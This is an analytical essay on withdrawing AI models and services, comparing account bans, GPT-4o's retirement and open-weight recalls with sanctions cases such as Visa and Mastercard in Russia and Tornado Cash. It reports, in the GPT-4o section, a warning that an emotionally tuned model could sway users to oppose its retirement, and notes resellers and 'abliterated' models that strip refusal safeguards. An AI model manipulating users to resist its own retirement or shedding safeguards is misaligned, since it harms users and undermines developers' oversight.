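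According to 袁's account of the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026. It received 398,000 appeals and upheld 42,000, or about one in nine. Over the first nine months of the year, 5–7% of its roughly $33 billion in revenue, or $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion, came from customers it later found had broken its rules.

The figures cover every country and every kind of violation, including spam and fraud, though 袁 assumes that Chinese users account for a large part of them. They do show that a customer can spend a good deal of money before Anthropic catches them. 袁 also describes a user in China who was so careful at first that he wrote to Claude only in English. He kept his account for over a year, then lost it because Anthropic's system classified him as under 18. Like the programmers GitHub blocked in Iran, he would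 have had a weak case for an appeal, since he was somewhere Anthropic doesn't serve.

Unofficial resellers don't always supply the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 such resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Most of these researchers worked in places where access is restricted, such as China. The study also tested 24 models sold by three of the resellers, and 11 gave answers that lacked the patterns typical of the advertised model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% when accessed through Google, while the models sold under that name by the three resellers each scored about 37%.

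Some people who think they have got around a cutoff may therefore be using a much weaker model. Zhang and colleagues tested models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, so their results don't show how often resellers pass off other models as Claude. Buyers usually have nobody to complain to, because anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17 services. Four of the 17 have already closed.

### GPT-4o and its defenders

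In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the standard model in ChatGPT. Many users were furious, and OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o for paying customers. According to *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), OpenAI announced in early 2026 that developers' access through the API would end that February. The retirement went ahead, after the protest had kept GPT-4o available for about six more months.

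The campaign, named Keep4o, drew users who were attached to GPT-4o and users who relied on it for work, though much of the press treated it as a story about people in love with a chatbot. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025), a comparison of reactions in Japanese and English, quotes a Japanese user who "cried all morning" and compared the old model to a friend. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of 1,482 posts, found this kind of attachment in only 402 of them, or 27%. Other users complained that they had spent months learning GPT-4o's quirks and building work routines around it, and one called losing it without notice "a huge blow to business". In 93 posts, people described both an emotional bond and a practical dependence.

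OpenAI's conduct upset people about as much as the loss did. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted tens of thousands of Keep4o posts by theme. About 8,500 described people's experiences with GPT-4o, and about 8,800 were about OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. Notice periods and the quality of the replacement were also common topics. Posts from a campaign overrepresent its angriest members, so these figures don't measure how the average ChatGPT user felt.

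Losing a chatbot may have some benefits for most people. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 625 Americans who used ChatGPT every day. Those who were paid $40 a week to give up AI for two weeks felt less lonely and spent more time with other people. However, 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mostly for practical purposes, and the experiment included only people willing to stop for that amount, which someone who relied on GPT-4o for comfort would probably have refused.

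Before withdrawing a model, a developer can look for users whom the loss might distress. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), published four months before OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, used automated tools to look for emotional use in over 3 million conversations without anyone reading them, and surveyed more than 4,000 users. The same methods could help a developer estimate how many such users there are and prepare support for them.

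OpenAI removed GPT-4o for commercial reasons, which limits the comparison with a safety withdrawal. It could restore the model because no law or known danger prevented it. Anthropic needed the government's permission to restore Fable 5 in June 2026, so it could not have done so in response to customer complaints alone. Restoring a model only to paying customers would also be a poor compromise if the danger were misuse, because a subscription fee would do little to stop a criminal.

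Users would suffer much the same distress and lost work whatever the reason for a withdrawal, and a safety withdrawal may have to come without notice. A technically better replacement is not enough to prevent protest, since many people still wanted the old model after GPT-5 replaced it. Protest matters most when a developer withdraws a model voluntarily because of an early and uncertain warning. The developer would face thousands of angry customers and have little evidence to show them, and users have learned from OpenAI's reversal that complaining can work.

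The qualities that make people defend a model could be dangerous. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to respond to people's emotions can influence them until they actively oppose its retirement. GPT-4o did not need to plan anything for this to happen. If a developer discovered that a popular model was manipulating its users, those users might be the least likely to believe it.

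### Whom a cutoff stops

A cutoff works best on people who don't care much about keeping access or who obey the rules. A casual user tries another chatbot or waits. An employee whose company forbids workarounds goes without, at least at work. Ant's staff and the customers of Beijing's resellers kept using Claude because it was worth the money and trouble to them. A criminal or a foreign intelligence service may want a particular model even more, and won't worry about breaking its terms of service.

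As a hypothetical example, suppose a model has a million users, 1,000 of whom want to do serious harm with it. A cutoff intended as a safety measure stops 90% of the ordinary users but only 30% of the dangerous ones. Nearly 900,000 harmless people and 300 dangerous ones would lose access, leaving about 100,000 ordinary users and 700 dangerous ones. The dangerous share of users would rise from 0.1% to 0.7%.

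Stopping those 300 may still be worthwhile if each would have committed a separate fraud, but it achieves much less if a single success would be a catastrophe. If each dangerous user independently had a one in 1,000 chance of succeeding, the cutoff would lower the chance of at least one success from 63% to 50%. The real improvement could be smaller, because the people who get around a cutoff are probably more skilled than those who give up.

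Nobody has measured how many would-be criminals a cutoff deters, and 30% could be too low. Some misuse is impulsive, and a day's delay may prevent it. Workarounds also cost money, can leave evidence for investigators, and may get the buyer only a fake model from a reseller. But resellers can also weaken safeguards. Zhang and colleagues found that some resold models scored nearly twice as high as the official version on a measure of harmful answers, so a buyer with bad intentions may get more help from a reseller than from the developer.

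These workarounds all fail in a full shutdown, as APIYI's customers found when Fable 5 was shut down in June 2026. A determined user then has to get the same help from a different model. How much a full shutdown reduces misuse therefore depends largely on how much more capable the withdrawn model is than the best one still available.

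## How replacements are built, and what that does to the next cutoff

Governments and large companies that lose a service can switch or wait, but over several years they can also pay for a substitute of their own, so that the next cutoff does less damage.

Whether a substitute is worth building depends on how likely another cutoff seems. Suppose losing a payment service would cost a country 10,000 without a substitute and 1,000 with one, and the substitute costs 2,000 to build. It saves 9,000 if a cutoff comes, so it is worth building once the chance of a cutoff exceeds about 22%. A government that puts the chance at 5% expects to save only 450 and is right not to build it. If a first cutoff raises its estimate to 40%, it expects to save 3,600, which is more than the substitute costs.

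Even a brief and almost harmless first cutoff may be enough to make the target build a replacement, because the decision depends on what the target learns the supplier can be made to do, not on the damage done. Restoring the service a week later doesn't change what the target has learned.

### Visa and Mastercard in Russia

On 21 March 2014, after Russia annexed Crimea, Visa and Mastercard blocked the cards of three Russian banks without notice because of US sanctions, according to TASS's *Russian-issued Mastercard, Visa to keep functioning in Russia*. Euromoney's *Russia plans launch of payment system after Visa/MasterCard sanction debacle* counts four banks and says the networks restored their services within days. Few ordinary Russians lost anything, but the Kremlin realised a much wider cutoff was possible, according to The Moscow Times' *MasterCard, Visa Now Process Russian Payments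 Through Sanction-Proof System* (2015). The two American companies handled about 90% of the country's card transactions.

When someone pays by card, the shop's bank must ask the customer's bank to approve the payment. This request travels through a central hub called a switch, and whoever runs the switch can block the request. Russia therefore needed to run the switch to protect itself, but it could keep Visa and Mastercard.

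In May 2014, President Putin signed a law on a national payment system that demanded a huge security deposit, which at first looked likely to drive both networks out of the country, The Moscow Times (2014) reported. Russia ended up using the deposit as a threat, and a network could stay if it moved its processing to the new Russian system. If it processed its Russian transactions abroad, it would have to put up so much money that it could no longer make a profit in Russia, according to BOFIT's *Russia launches its own national card payment system* (2015), a bulletin from a research institute at the Bank of Finland.

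Russia's replacement system was not ready for the next cutoff. Russia had set up a state-owned processor, the National Payment Card System (NSPK), in July 2014, but by December Visa and Mastercard had not yet moved their transactions to it. That month the United States banned American companies from providing services to firms in Crimea, and a week later both networks said they could no longer support cards there, according to Reuters' *Visa, MasterCard stop supporting bank cards in Crimea*.

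Mastercard finished moving in April 2015 and Visa in late May, about 14 months after the first cutoff. The central bank has since dated the transfer to 2014, but its deputy head announced the 2015 dates at the time. Both companies gave up the ability to stop domestic payments in order to stay in a large market, and they kept most of that market for nearly seven more years.

NSPK also launched a Russian card, Mir, in late 2015. According to *Russia prepared for 8 years to be cut off from the West* (Daniel, 2022), few people wanted the card until the government required public employees and people on benefits to receive their money on it. The shares below are for the fourth quarter of each year and come from the Bank of Russia's *National Payment System Oversight Results 2021–2022* (2023).

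| Year | Mir's share of cards issued | Share of card transactions in Russia | Share of their value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 19.2% | 20.5% | 17.8% |
| 2019 | 25.2% | 23.7% | 20.6% |
| 2020 | 30.6% | 29.4% | 23.9% |
| 2021 | 32.5% | 32.3% | 25.7% |
| 2022 | 41.2% | 49.4% | 41.3% |

At the end of 2021, after six years of state support, Mir handled only about a quarter of the money Russians spent and transferred by card. Anyone who judged Russia's dependence by that figure would have expected a cutoff to be devastating.

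Visa and Mastercard announced their departure on 5 March 2022, soon after Russia invaded Ukraine. Mastercard (2022) first said that its network would no longer support cards from Russian banks, wherever people used them. A day later it added that payments inside Russia went through the central bank's switch and that it could not block them. The Bank of Russia's *Visa and MasterCard payment cards continue to operate as normal in Russia* (2022) likewise told cardholders that they could still shop, withdraw cash and send money to other cards.

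The cutoff, which took effect on 10 March, stopped Russian Visa and Mastercard cards from working abroad and in foreign online shops, and it also stopped Apple Pay and Google Pay, according to the Bank of Russia's *All payment cards issued by Russian banks continue to operate as normal* (2022). Very little changed for someone buying groceries in Kazan with a plastic card.

Mir's share of card spending rose by nearly 16 percentage points in 2022, compared with less than two the year before. By the end of 2024 there were 400.6 million Mir cards, about 78% of all cards in Russia, and they accounted for two-thirds of card transactions (Bank of Russia, *National Payment System Oversight Results 2024*, 2025). By April 2026 there were 493.9 million (Bank of Russia, *National Payment System*, 2026), though pensioners, civil servants and people on welfare are given one whether they want it or not.

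The old cards have been hard to get rid of. Interfax's *Share of Visa, Mastercard on Russian market less than 17%* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a central bank official put the share of Visa and Mastercard at just under 17% and complained that NSPK was paying to keep them working. Banks had extended the cards' expiry dates, in some cases indefinitely, although the security certificates in expired cards' chips had stopped working in January 2025. Meduza's *Russia moves to phase out Visa and Mastercard* (2026) reports that NSPK plans to cut the fee banks earn on these cards to 1% in 2027 and to nothing in 2028. Banks would then lose money by issuing them.

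### Why payments abroad were harder to replace

The Russian government could order every bank in the country to use its payment switch, but it could not make a hotel in Antalya accept Mir cards. In March 2022 the central bank listed nine places abroad that accepted Mir, including Turkey, Vietnam, Armenia and Kazakhstan, and advised travellers to take cash as well.

The list soon got shorter. The Moscow Times (2022) reported that in September the US Treasury warned foreign banks that dealing with Mir risked helping Russia evade sanctions, and two of Turkey's largest banks suspended it within days. All five Turkish banks that had accepted Mir eventually dropped it. Uzbekistan's national processing centre also stopped handling the cards later in September. A deputy governor of the country's central bank said it was difficult to tell whether a cardholder was under sanctions, according to American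 Banker's *U.S. sanctions threat zaps Russia's homegrown Mir cards in setback*. Adobe had a similar difficulty in Venezuela and also chose to block everyone.

Swift, the network that banks use to send each other payment instructions, is harder still to replace. It doesn't move the money itself, but a bank that cannot send instructions has trouble making payments. Swift is a Belgian cooperative, so it must obey EU sanctions. On 15 March 2012, Swift (2012) announced that in two days it would disconnect the Iranian banks that the EU had sanctioned. Its chief executive called this "an extraordinary and unprecedented step". Swift connected more than 10,000 institutions in 210 countries at the time.

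Russia saw Iranian banks cut off from Swift and heard Western politicians propose the same for Russia in 2014. Its central bank built its own messaging system, SPFS, before Swift had disconnected any Russian banks. In March 2022, the EU had Swift disconnect seven of them.

SPFS has worked inside Russia, where it carried over 98% of financial messages by April 2024, according to TASS's *Almost 100% of financial transactions inside Russia go through domestic SWIFT equivalent*. Abroad it has grown slowly, from 106 foreign users at the end of 2022 to 177 at the end of 2024, according to the Bank of Russia's figures and Interfax's *18 non-residents from 4 countries join Financial Messaging System in 2024* (2025). The 2024 figure is less than 2% of the number of institutions Swift connected in 2012. A foreign bank gains little by joining a network that few of its other partners use, and joining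 may attract the US Treasury's attention.

Russian companies still trade abroad, mostly in ways that don't require Swift messages. Re: Russia, an analysis site, describes offsetting payments, in which an exporter leaves its earnings abroad and uses them to pay for another Russian firm's imports, and the importer then repays the exporter in roubles at home. Companies also use cryptocurrency, intermediaries in Dubai and even barter, such as Chinese cars for Russian wheat. Together these methods support more than $700 billion of trade. Re: Russia calls the system costly and fragile, but it also reports that an official boasted to Putin that offsetting payments take only a few days and cost about as much as an ordinary Swift transfer. The official had reason to exaggerate, though Re: Russia cites an independent economist with a similar view.

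### Huawei without Google

Huawei's experience showed the same division between home and abroad. In May 2019, the US Commerce Department put the Chinese company on a list of firms that American companies may not supply without a licence. Google stopped providing its apps and services for new Huawei phones.

People who already owned a Huawei phone fared much better. Within days the department issued a 90-day licence that let American companies keep supporting existing phones and networks, and extended it several times, until August 2020. Owners kept Gmail, Google Maps and Google's app store, but the Mate 30, launched in September 2019, came without them. Huawei could still use the core of Android, because Google publishes that code for anyone to copy.

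Losing Google's services made no difference to Huawei's customers in China, where the services were already blocked, but many people abroad did not want a phone without them. In June 2019 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, confirmed that the company's phone sales outside China had fallen by 40% in a month. Huawei's consumer revenue fell by about half in 2021, but that fall is harder to attribute to the loss of Google's services because the United States had also restricted Huawei's supply of advanced chips in 2020.

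Huawei announced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, three months after the cutoff and put it on phones in 2021. By early 2024, HarmonyOS had a slightly larger share of phone sales in China than Apple's iOS. That October, Huawei released a version that no longer runs Android apps, so developers have to write separate ones. Chinese developers have good reason to do that for tens of millions of customers, but few foreign developers do, and the phones Huawei sold outside China in 2025 still ran software based on Android.

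If Google could withdraw Android from Huawei tomorrow, Huawei's Chinese customers would hardly notice. Building a replacement took Huawei about five years and required a home market of over a billion people, which very few sanctions targets have.

### Weaponized interdependence

Farrell and Newman (2019), two political scientists, gave the best-known account of why these cutoffs are possible. They argue that global networks tend to develop a few hubs through which almost everything passes, instead of spreading power around as people once expected. They also argue that a government with authority over a hub can use it against others, which they call "weaponized interdependence". The government can watch what passes through the hub (the "panopticon effect") or shut someone out of it (the "chokepoint effect").

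Besides having the hub on its territory, a government needs laws and agencies that can force the hub to obey. According to Farrell and Newman, the United States in 2019 had these for finance but not for the internet. It could spy on a great deal of internet traffic, but it had no institutions for making its online companies exclude other countries. The Commerce Department's June 2026 letter to Anthropic suggests that the government can now use export control to make AI companies exclude other countries, at least until somebody challenges it in court.

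Farrell and Newman also expected cutoffs to become less effective with use. Countries stay in a network only as long as it does them more good than harm, and every cutoff adds to the harm expected by anyone who might be next. They cite China's decision to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips after the United States cut off the telecoms company ZTE. They also quote Putin, who said in 2014 that the Americans were "cutting the branch they are sitting on". Farrell and Newman thought the greatest danger to American power would come from allies in Europe, which control some of the hubs or could build credible alternatives.

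Another political scientist, Daniel Drezner, doubts that leaving is so easy. In *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) stresses network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. They make existing networks harder to leave and rival networks extremely hard to build from scratch. He called the efforts of Russia, China and Europe to move away from the dollar "fitful at best and feeble at worst". But he also gives an example that supports the opposing view. China withheld rare-earth metals from Japan during a dispute in 2010, which weakened China's own leverage in the long term.

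Since then Russia has provided evidence for both views. Dollars and euros made up 15% or less of the payments for its foreign trade in 2025, by Re: Russia's estimate, so its move away from them is no longer feeble. But the rouble has not become more attractive to anyone else, and SPFS has grown slowly abroad, as Drezner would have predicted. Replacing a service seems to be very hard when each user is waiting for the others to move, but feasible if one government can move them all at once.

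By that test, hosted AI models should be fairly easy to leave. A bank cannot usefully leave Swift unless the banks it deals with leave too, but it can replace Claude with another model without needing them to switch. Most of the work, such as testing and reconnecting software, happens inside the bank. Drezner also expects chokepoints to be more fragile in industries where new inventions can quickly displace old ones, and AI is one of those industries.

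Building a replacement for a leading AI model is harder than building one for a card processing system. Card processing was a mature technology in 2014, and Russia needed only a switch that worked. A country that tries to build a match for a leading AI model needs scarce chips and a lot of money, and by the time it finishes, a different model will be leading. Most customers can therefore only choose among existing suppliers.

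### What AI customers did after June 2026

Four days after Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Gordon (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* that the order might greatly help open models, including those from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The available figures show a move towards open models, but most of it happened before the suspension.

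| Measure | Before the suspension | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models' share of tokens on OpenRouter | Over 45% (spring 2026) | 46.4% (July) |
| Anthropic's share of tokens on OpenRouter | 19.1% (week before Fable 5's launch) | About 12% (August) |
| Share of AI-buying firms that pay for a model-serving platform | 4.5% (January) | 6.1% (July) |

Digital Applied (2026), a marketing firm, reports that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, rose from less than 2% to over 45% in the year before the suspension. It attributes the rise to cost, availability and developer choice. Forkast, a trade publication, presents the July figure as evidence that American businesses are "routing around" government restrictions. If the two counts are comparable, the share barely changed between them. If the suspension had frightened many people away from American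 suppliers, the shift should have appeared first on OpenRouter, where switching is easy.

Anthropic's own share did fall, but it is hard to say how much of the fall the suspension caused, because the summer also brought cheap competitors such as GLM-5.2, and different analysts compiled the June and August figures. Token share is also a poor measure of spending. Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic's 12% of tokens accounted for roughly half of all spending on OpenRouter. Customers were therefore paying about seven times as much for an Anthropic token as for the average token from anyone else. A firm that moves its routine work to a cheap Chinese model and keeps Claude for difficult work will seem to have almost left if only its tokens are counted.

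The third row comes from the payments company Ramp, as reported in another Fortune article (2026). Model-serving platforms run open-weight models, many of them Chinese, for their customers. Even if the whole increase since January had come after 12 June, which is unlikely, it would amount to 16 firms in every thousand that buy AI. Some of those firms presumably still pay Anthropic or OpenAI. Fortune reports that the two companies still dominate what American businesses buy, and that businesses try the alternatives for low prices, control and privacy.

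These are mostly American customers or developers, who may have felt less threatened than foreigners did. The reaction in Europe was much louder. Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* recounts how French politicians across the political spectrum treated the suspension as a warning. Jordan Bardella, on the far right, urged support for Mistral, the leading French AI developer. Bruno Retailleau, a conservative, said that a nation dependent on others for technology could be unplugged overnight. Jean-Luc Mélenchon, on the far left, spoke of "a digital colony of the U.S." A European Commission spokesperson said the episode showed the need for technological sovereignty.

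None of them announced that a ministry or company had cancelled a contract, and a speech in favour of Mistral doesn't show that anyone has started using it. Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, also thinks that European users would lose a lot by giving up the strongest American models. Banks and hospitals need them to find holes in their software before attackers do. This would matter less if Europe had an equally good model, but its alarm suggests that it doesn't.

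Russia's history is a reason not to dismiss the speeches entirely. A count of Russian card transactions at the end of March 2014 would have shown no switching, and the law that later protected them was still weeks away. The AI usage figures stop in August, about two months after the suspension, so switching may have begun later there too. Governments that want a domestic supplier can also require their own offices to use it, as Russia did with Mir.

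### The International Criminal Court's new software

The International Criminal Court had a stronger reason to switch suppliers than any of Anthropic's customers, because its prosecutor had lost his email and its other officials could expect the same. In October 2025 the Court confirmed that it would replace Microsoft's office programs with openDesk, a set of open-source programs for documents, email and video calls. The German government owns the company that develops openDesk. Because the code is open, the Court could in principle keep running its copy even if the company withdrew support.

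It is less clear how far the Court has moved away from American software. The US reportedly issued a licence for the Court's software a year after the announcement, which would have had little purpose if the Court had stopped using American products. The Court may have needed them only for specialised tasks, since openDesk covers ordinary office work and a court also has to manage evidence and case files. Even so, eight months passed between the first sanctions on the prosecutor and the decision to switch, and at least another year passed without a complete switch.

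Choosing a non-American supplier also offers limited protection. The Dutch firm ProcoliX dropped the Court for fear of American sanctions, and Turkish banks dropped Mir for the same reason.

### New suppliers have governments too

Forrester advised its clients not to respond to the June suspension by simply buying a foreign model. A European or Chinese model is subject to its own government and export controls, and for an American company, a Chinese supplier also raises a more direct concern about state access to its data. A French model that runs on an American company's cloud still depends on the United States, and one that runs in France on American chips may too, because the chips eventually need replacing.

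Russia has gone furthest in exchanging one dependence for another. After Visa and Mastercard left, its largest bank turned to China's UnionPay to issue cards that might work abroad. China is now Russia's main trading partner and the main hub for its payments, and the yuan substitutes for the reserve currencies it lost. Yet large Chinese state banks generally refuse to deal with Russia, and smaller ones demand high fees or complicated collateral. According to Re: Russia, the country depends more on China today than it ever did on the Western financial system. That is a strong claim, but with only one supplier willing to serve it, Russia is certainly in a poor position to bargain.

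The objection applies much less to adding a supplier than to switching suppliers. Suppose an American and a French developer each have a 5% chance of cutting off a particular customer in a given year. A customer that switches from one to the other still faces a 5% chance. If it can use either, and the two risks are independent, the chance of losing both in the same year is 0.25%. Forrester recommends a similar approach, with foreign or locally run models as a backup for American ones.

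A safety withdrawal fits this calculation less well. If researchers found that a common training method produced models with a dangerous flaw, both developers might have to withdraw their models in the same week. Or the backup's developer or government might disagree about the danger and keep the model available when it ought to be withdrawn. In a sanctions cutoff, substitution defeats the purpose only if the target finds something good enough. After a safety withdrawal, it does no harm if a hospital moves to a weaker or better-guarded model, which is roughly what most of Fable 5's customers did. The withdrawal would fail if the people it was meant to stop moved to an equally capable model from a supplier that had learned from what happened in June to stay out of the US government's reach.

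## Copies that the supplier cannot recall

Visa, Microsoft and Anthropic could each end a service because they ran it. The closest parallel to an open-weight model in the sanctions record is Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from. The US government sanctioned it in 2022, even though it has run without an operator since 2020.

### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash runs on the Ethereum blockchain, where anyone can see which address has paid which. A user pays a fixed amount, such as 1 ether (Ethereum's currency), into a shared pool and receives a secret key. Whoever holds the key can later withdraw the same amount to a new address. If 1,000 people have each paid in, an observer has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing whose deposit was withdrawn.

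At first the developers could change or remove the pools. In 2020 they permanently gave up this control in a "ceremony" with more than 1,100 users, according to *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), the appeals-court opinion that later decided the program's legal status. Since then the pools have followed their original instructions, and nobody can switch them off.

OFAC sanctioned Tornado Cash on 8 August 2022. The U.S. Treasury (2022) said criminals had used it to launder more than $7 billion since 2019, including over $455 million stolen by the Lazarus Group, a hacking group run by North Korea.

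Companies acted within hours of the sanctions. Tornado Cash's website and GitHub account disappeared and the founders' email stopped working, BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported. GitHub also suspended the accounts of people who had contributed code. LWN, a news site about free software, suspected that thousands of copies of the code existed elsewhere and that trying to suppress it would only spread it further. In September OFAC explained that people could still work with the code as long as they did not use it to move money. GitHub then restored part of it, according to ForkLog's *GitHub partially unblocked Tornado Cash code repositories* (2022).

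The pools kept working throughout, but far fewer people used them. *Regulating Decentralized Systems* (Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues, 2024), a staff study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, compared activity before and after the sanctions, using data from January 2020 to December 2023.

| Weekly average | Before the sanctions | After the sanctions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposits | 1,184 | 307 | −74% |
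| Withdrawals | 1,093 | 341 | −69% |
| New addresses making deposits | 297 | 70 | −76% |
| New addresses making withdrawals | 439 | 162 | −63% |

The study suggests two reasons for the fall. Without the websites, people had to send instructions to the program themselves, which takes some skill. Some cryptocurrency exchanges also began blocking transactions that involved Tornado Cash. The sanctions may not explain the whole fall, because the study did not adjust these counts for the general slump in cryptocurrency after 2021. But use dropped sharply right after the announcement and stayed low through the end of the data. Use was unlikely to reach zero, because US sanctions mostly bind Americans and many of the remaining users may have been foreigners acting lawfully.

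The program also remained useful to the people who stayed. After a rush of withdrawals the pools filled up again, and three of the four that the study examined held more ether on average than before the sanctions. The fourth pool, for deposits of 100 ether, held most of the money and lost more than the other three gained. Its shrinking would matter most to someone laundering a very large sum, so the sanctions may have inconvenienced large launderers more than small ones.

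Specialist firms called builders could have stopped the program almost completely. They assemble most of Ethereum's blocks, the batches of transactions that are added to the chain, and a transaction takes effect only when it is included in a block. For a year, many large builders went on including Tornado Cash transactions. A US court upheld the sanctions in August 2023, and by the end of that month builders responsible for 89% of blocks had stopped. Among the major builders, Titan Builder then handled nearly all the remaining Tornado Cash transactions, although it built only about a tenth of Ethereum's blocks.

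Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the program's resistance to censorship was fragile because it had come to depend so heavily on one firm. But that firm was enough to keep the program usable, even though nearly nine-tenths of the market had cooperated with the sanctions. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so a determined user who had to wait for one block in ten would wait about two minutes on average.

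In March 2024 the blockchain-analysis firm Elliptic reported that Lazarus, whose laundering had prompted the sanctions, was using Tornado Cash again. The group had moved to another mixer, Sinbad, but the authorities shut it down in November 2023. They could do so because Sinbad had operators and therefore something to seize.

Six users of Tornado Cash, one of whom had used it to donate anonymously to Ukraine, sued the Treasury and won on appeal in November 2024. The sanctions statute lets the government block "property" in which a foreigner has an interest. Judge Willett reasoned that property has to be something a person can own, and that an owner can normally keep other people out. He concluded that Tornado Cash's pools are not property because nobody can keep anyone out of them. He added that the sanctions did not stop the North Koreans from withdrawing their money. He distinguished the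 pools from programs that developers can still change, since those developers could obey a sanctions order by disconnecting the programs.

The following March, OFAC (2025) took Tornado Cash off its sanctions list but left Roman Semenov, one of the mixer's founders, on it. The Treasury cited "novel legal and policy issues", according to WorldECR's *Treasury lifts sanctions on crypto mixer Tornado Cash following legal challenge* (2025).

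For two and a half years, the sanctions affected websites, code hosts, exchanges, builders and the people who had written the program, but the program itself ran as before. Similarly, when Visa and Mastercard left Russia, their cards kept working inside the country because another operator processed domestic payments.

### Trying to recall published weights

A developer who publishes a model's weights gives up control permanently, much as Tornado Cash's developers did in the 2020 ceremony. In some ways the loss of control is greater, because people who download the model can run it privately on their own machines without anyone else's cooperation. Tornado Cash, by contrast, needs a builder's cooperation for every transaction, and anyone can count how often people use it.

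A developer that regrets publishing a model can close its own chatbot and API, delete the download page, and ask Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, to remove other people's copies. It can also put later versions under a stricter licence and warn users about the danger. But it can't alter a copy that someone already has, and it usually doesn't know who has one. This is why O'Brien and colleagues urge developers to keep control over access and to take care even with partners who hold the weights.

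Changing the licence is the least effective option. Many open-weight models come with a standard licence that lets anyone copy and modify them, and a developer normally can't withdraw that permission from people who already have the model. Even if it could, the change would mainly affect firms with lawyers and would be unlikely to stop someone planning a cyberattack.

Meta's takedown requests did little to contain LLaMA, a family of language models, after its weights leaked in 2023. In February, Meta had given the models to researchers who applied for access and agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on the message board 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to sites that hosted copies or tools for downloading them, but by mid-March a programmer had got the smallest model running on a laptop. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama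 2, for almost anyone to download.

Withdrawing a model quickly doesn't help much either. In April 2024 a team at Microsoft published WizardLM-2, then withdrew it within about a day because it had forgotten to test the model for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights put them back on Hugging Face. The weights of Meta's Galactica also remained available after the company took down the public demonstration in 2022.

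In autumn 2025, US senator Marsha Blackburn complained that Google's open-weight model Gemma had invented a criminal allegation about her. Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, a website where anyone could try it, and said it had never meant the model to answer factual questions from the public. Developers could still use Gemma through the API, and downloaded copies were unaffected. This was a fairly sensible response to the complaint, because casual visitors to the website were the people most likely to believe a false answer. It would have been a poor response if the model could design a pathogen, because people could still have used it through the API or a downloaded copy.

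National bans on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek had the same limit. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on DeepSeek because the company had not satisfactorily explained how it handled Italians' data. South Korea suspended new downloads of the app from February to April. The weights of DeepSeek's R1 model stayed on Hugging Face throughout, and Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their own clouds. An Italian firm could therefore use the model without sending anything to China, which largely met the regulators' objection. If they had objected to what R1 could do, the bans would have achieved very little.

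Delisting by platforms is probably the strongest of these measures because so many people download from one place. Chinese models account for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Hugging Face is an American company, so the US government could presumably order it to remove some of them. People would then have to look for those models elsewhere, such as on ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba. So far the government has not tried this. It debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against one, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

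Hugging Face doesn't remove much on its own initiative. Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site took down one model in November 2026 that its makers had marketed for cyberattacks. In July the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. Many were still there in November. A developer that wanted its model delisted would also have to find and report all the modified versions of it, and new ones would keep appearing.

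### How long before an open-weight model catches up

A hosted model is easier to withdraw, but the ability that made it dangerous may soon appear in an open-weight model. How long a withdrawal limits access to that ability depends on how far open-weight models trail the leading hosted ones, which several analysts have measured.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first matched an open-weight model's score on a general index of ability. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, uses a similar method with its own index. Mozilla uses the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 tests, eight of which have questions that are not public.

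Two estimates concern hacking in particular. Barry gives one in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, and Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports the other, from the UK's AI Security Institute.

| Source | What it measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months (best model), 6 months (best American model) |
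| Epoch AI | General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Semafor | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The difference between public and private tests is a reason for some caution about the shorter estimates. Developers can practise for a public test, and some of its questions may end up in the training data, so a model's score can overstate its ability. The hacking estimates are more relevant to a safety withdrawal, and they are a little longer than most of the general ones.

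By Raschka's measure, Amazon's open-weight model Ergo matched Claude Fable 5's score on 1 December 2026, 175 days after Fable 5 came out. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scores higher than Ergo, had been available for download since 4 November. Even if the US government had never lifted its June order, anyone with enough hardware could have run a model with a higher general score than Fable 5 within five months of Fable 5's launch.

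That comparison may make the open-weight models look better than they should. Fable 5 passes some requests to a weaker model, and Mozilla notes that one widely used ranking includes those fallbacks when scoring it. If Raschka's index does the same, the score understates the strength of the underlying model, which Mythos 5 shares. For the narrow task in Amazon's report, however, there was no delay, because other models could already do it.

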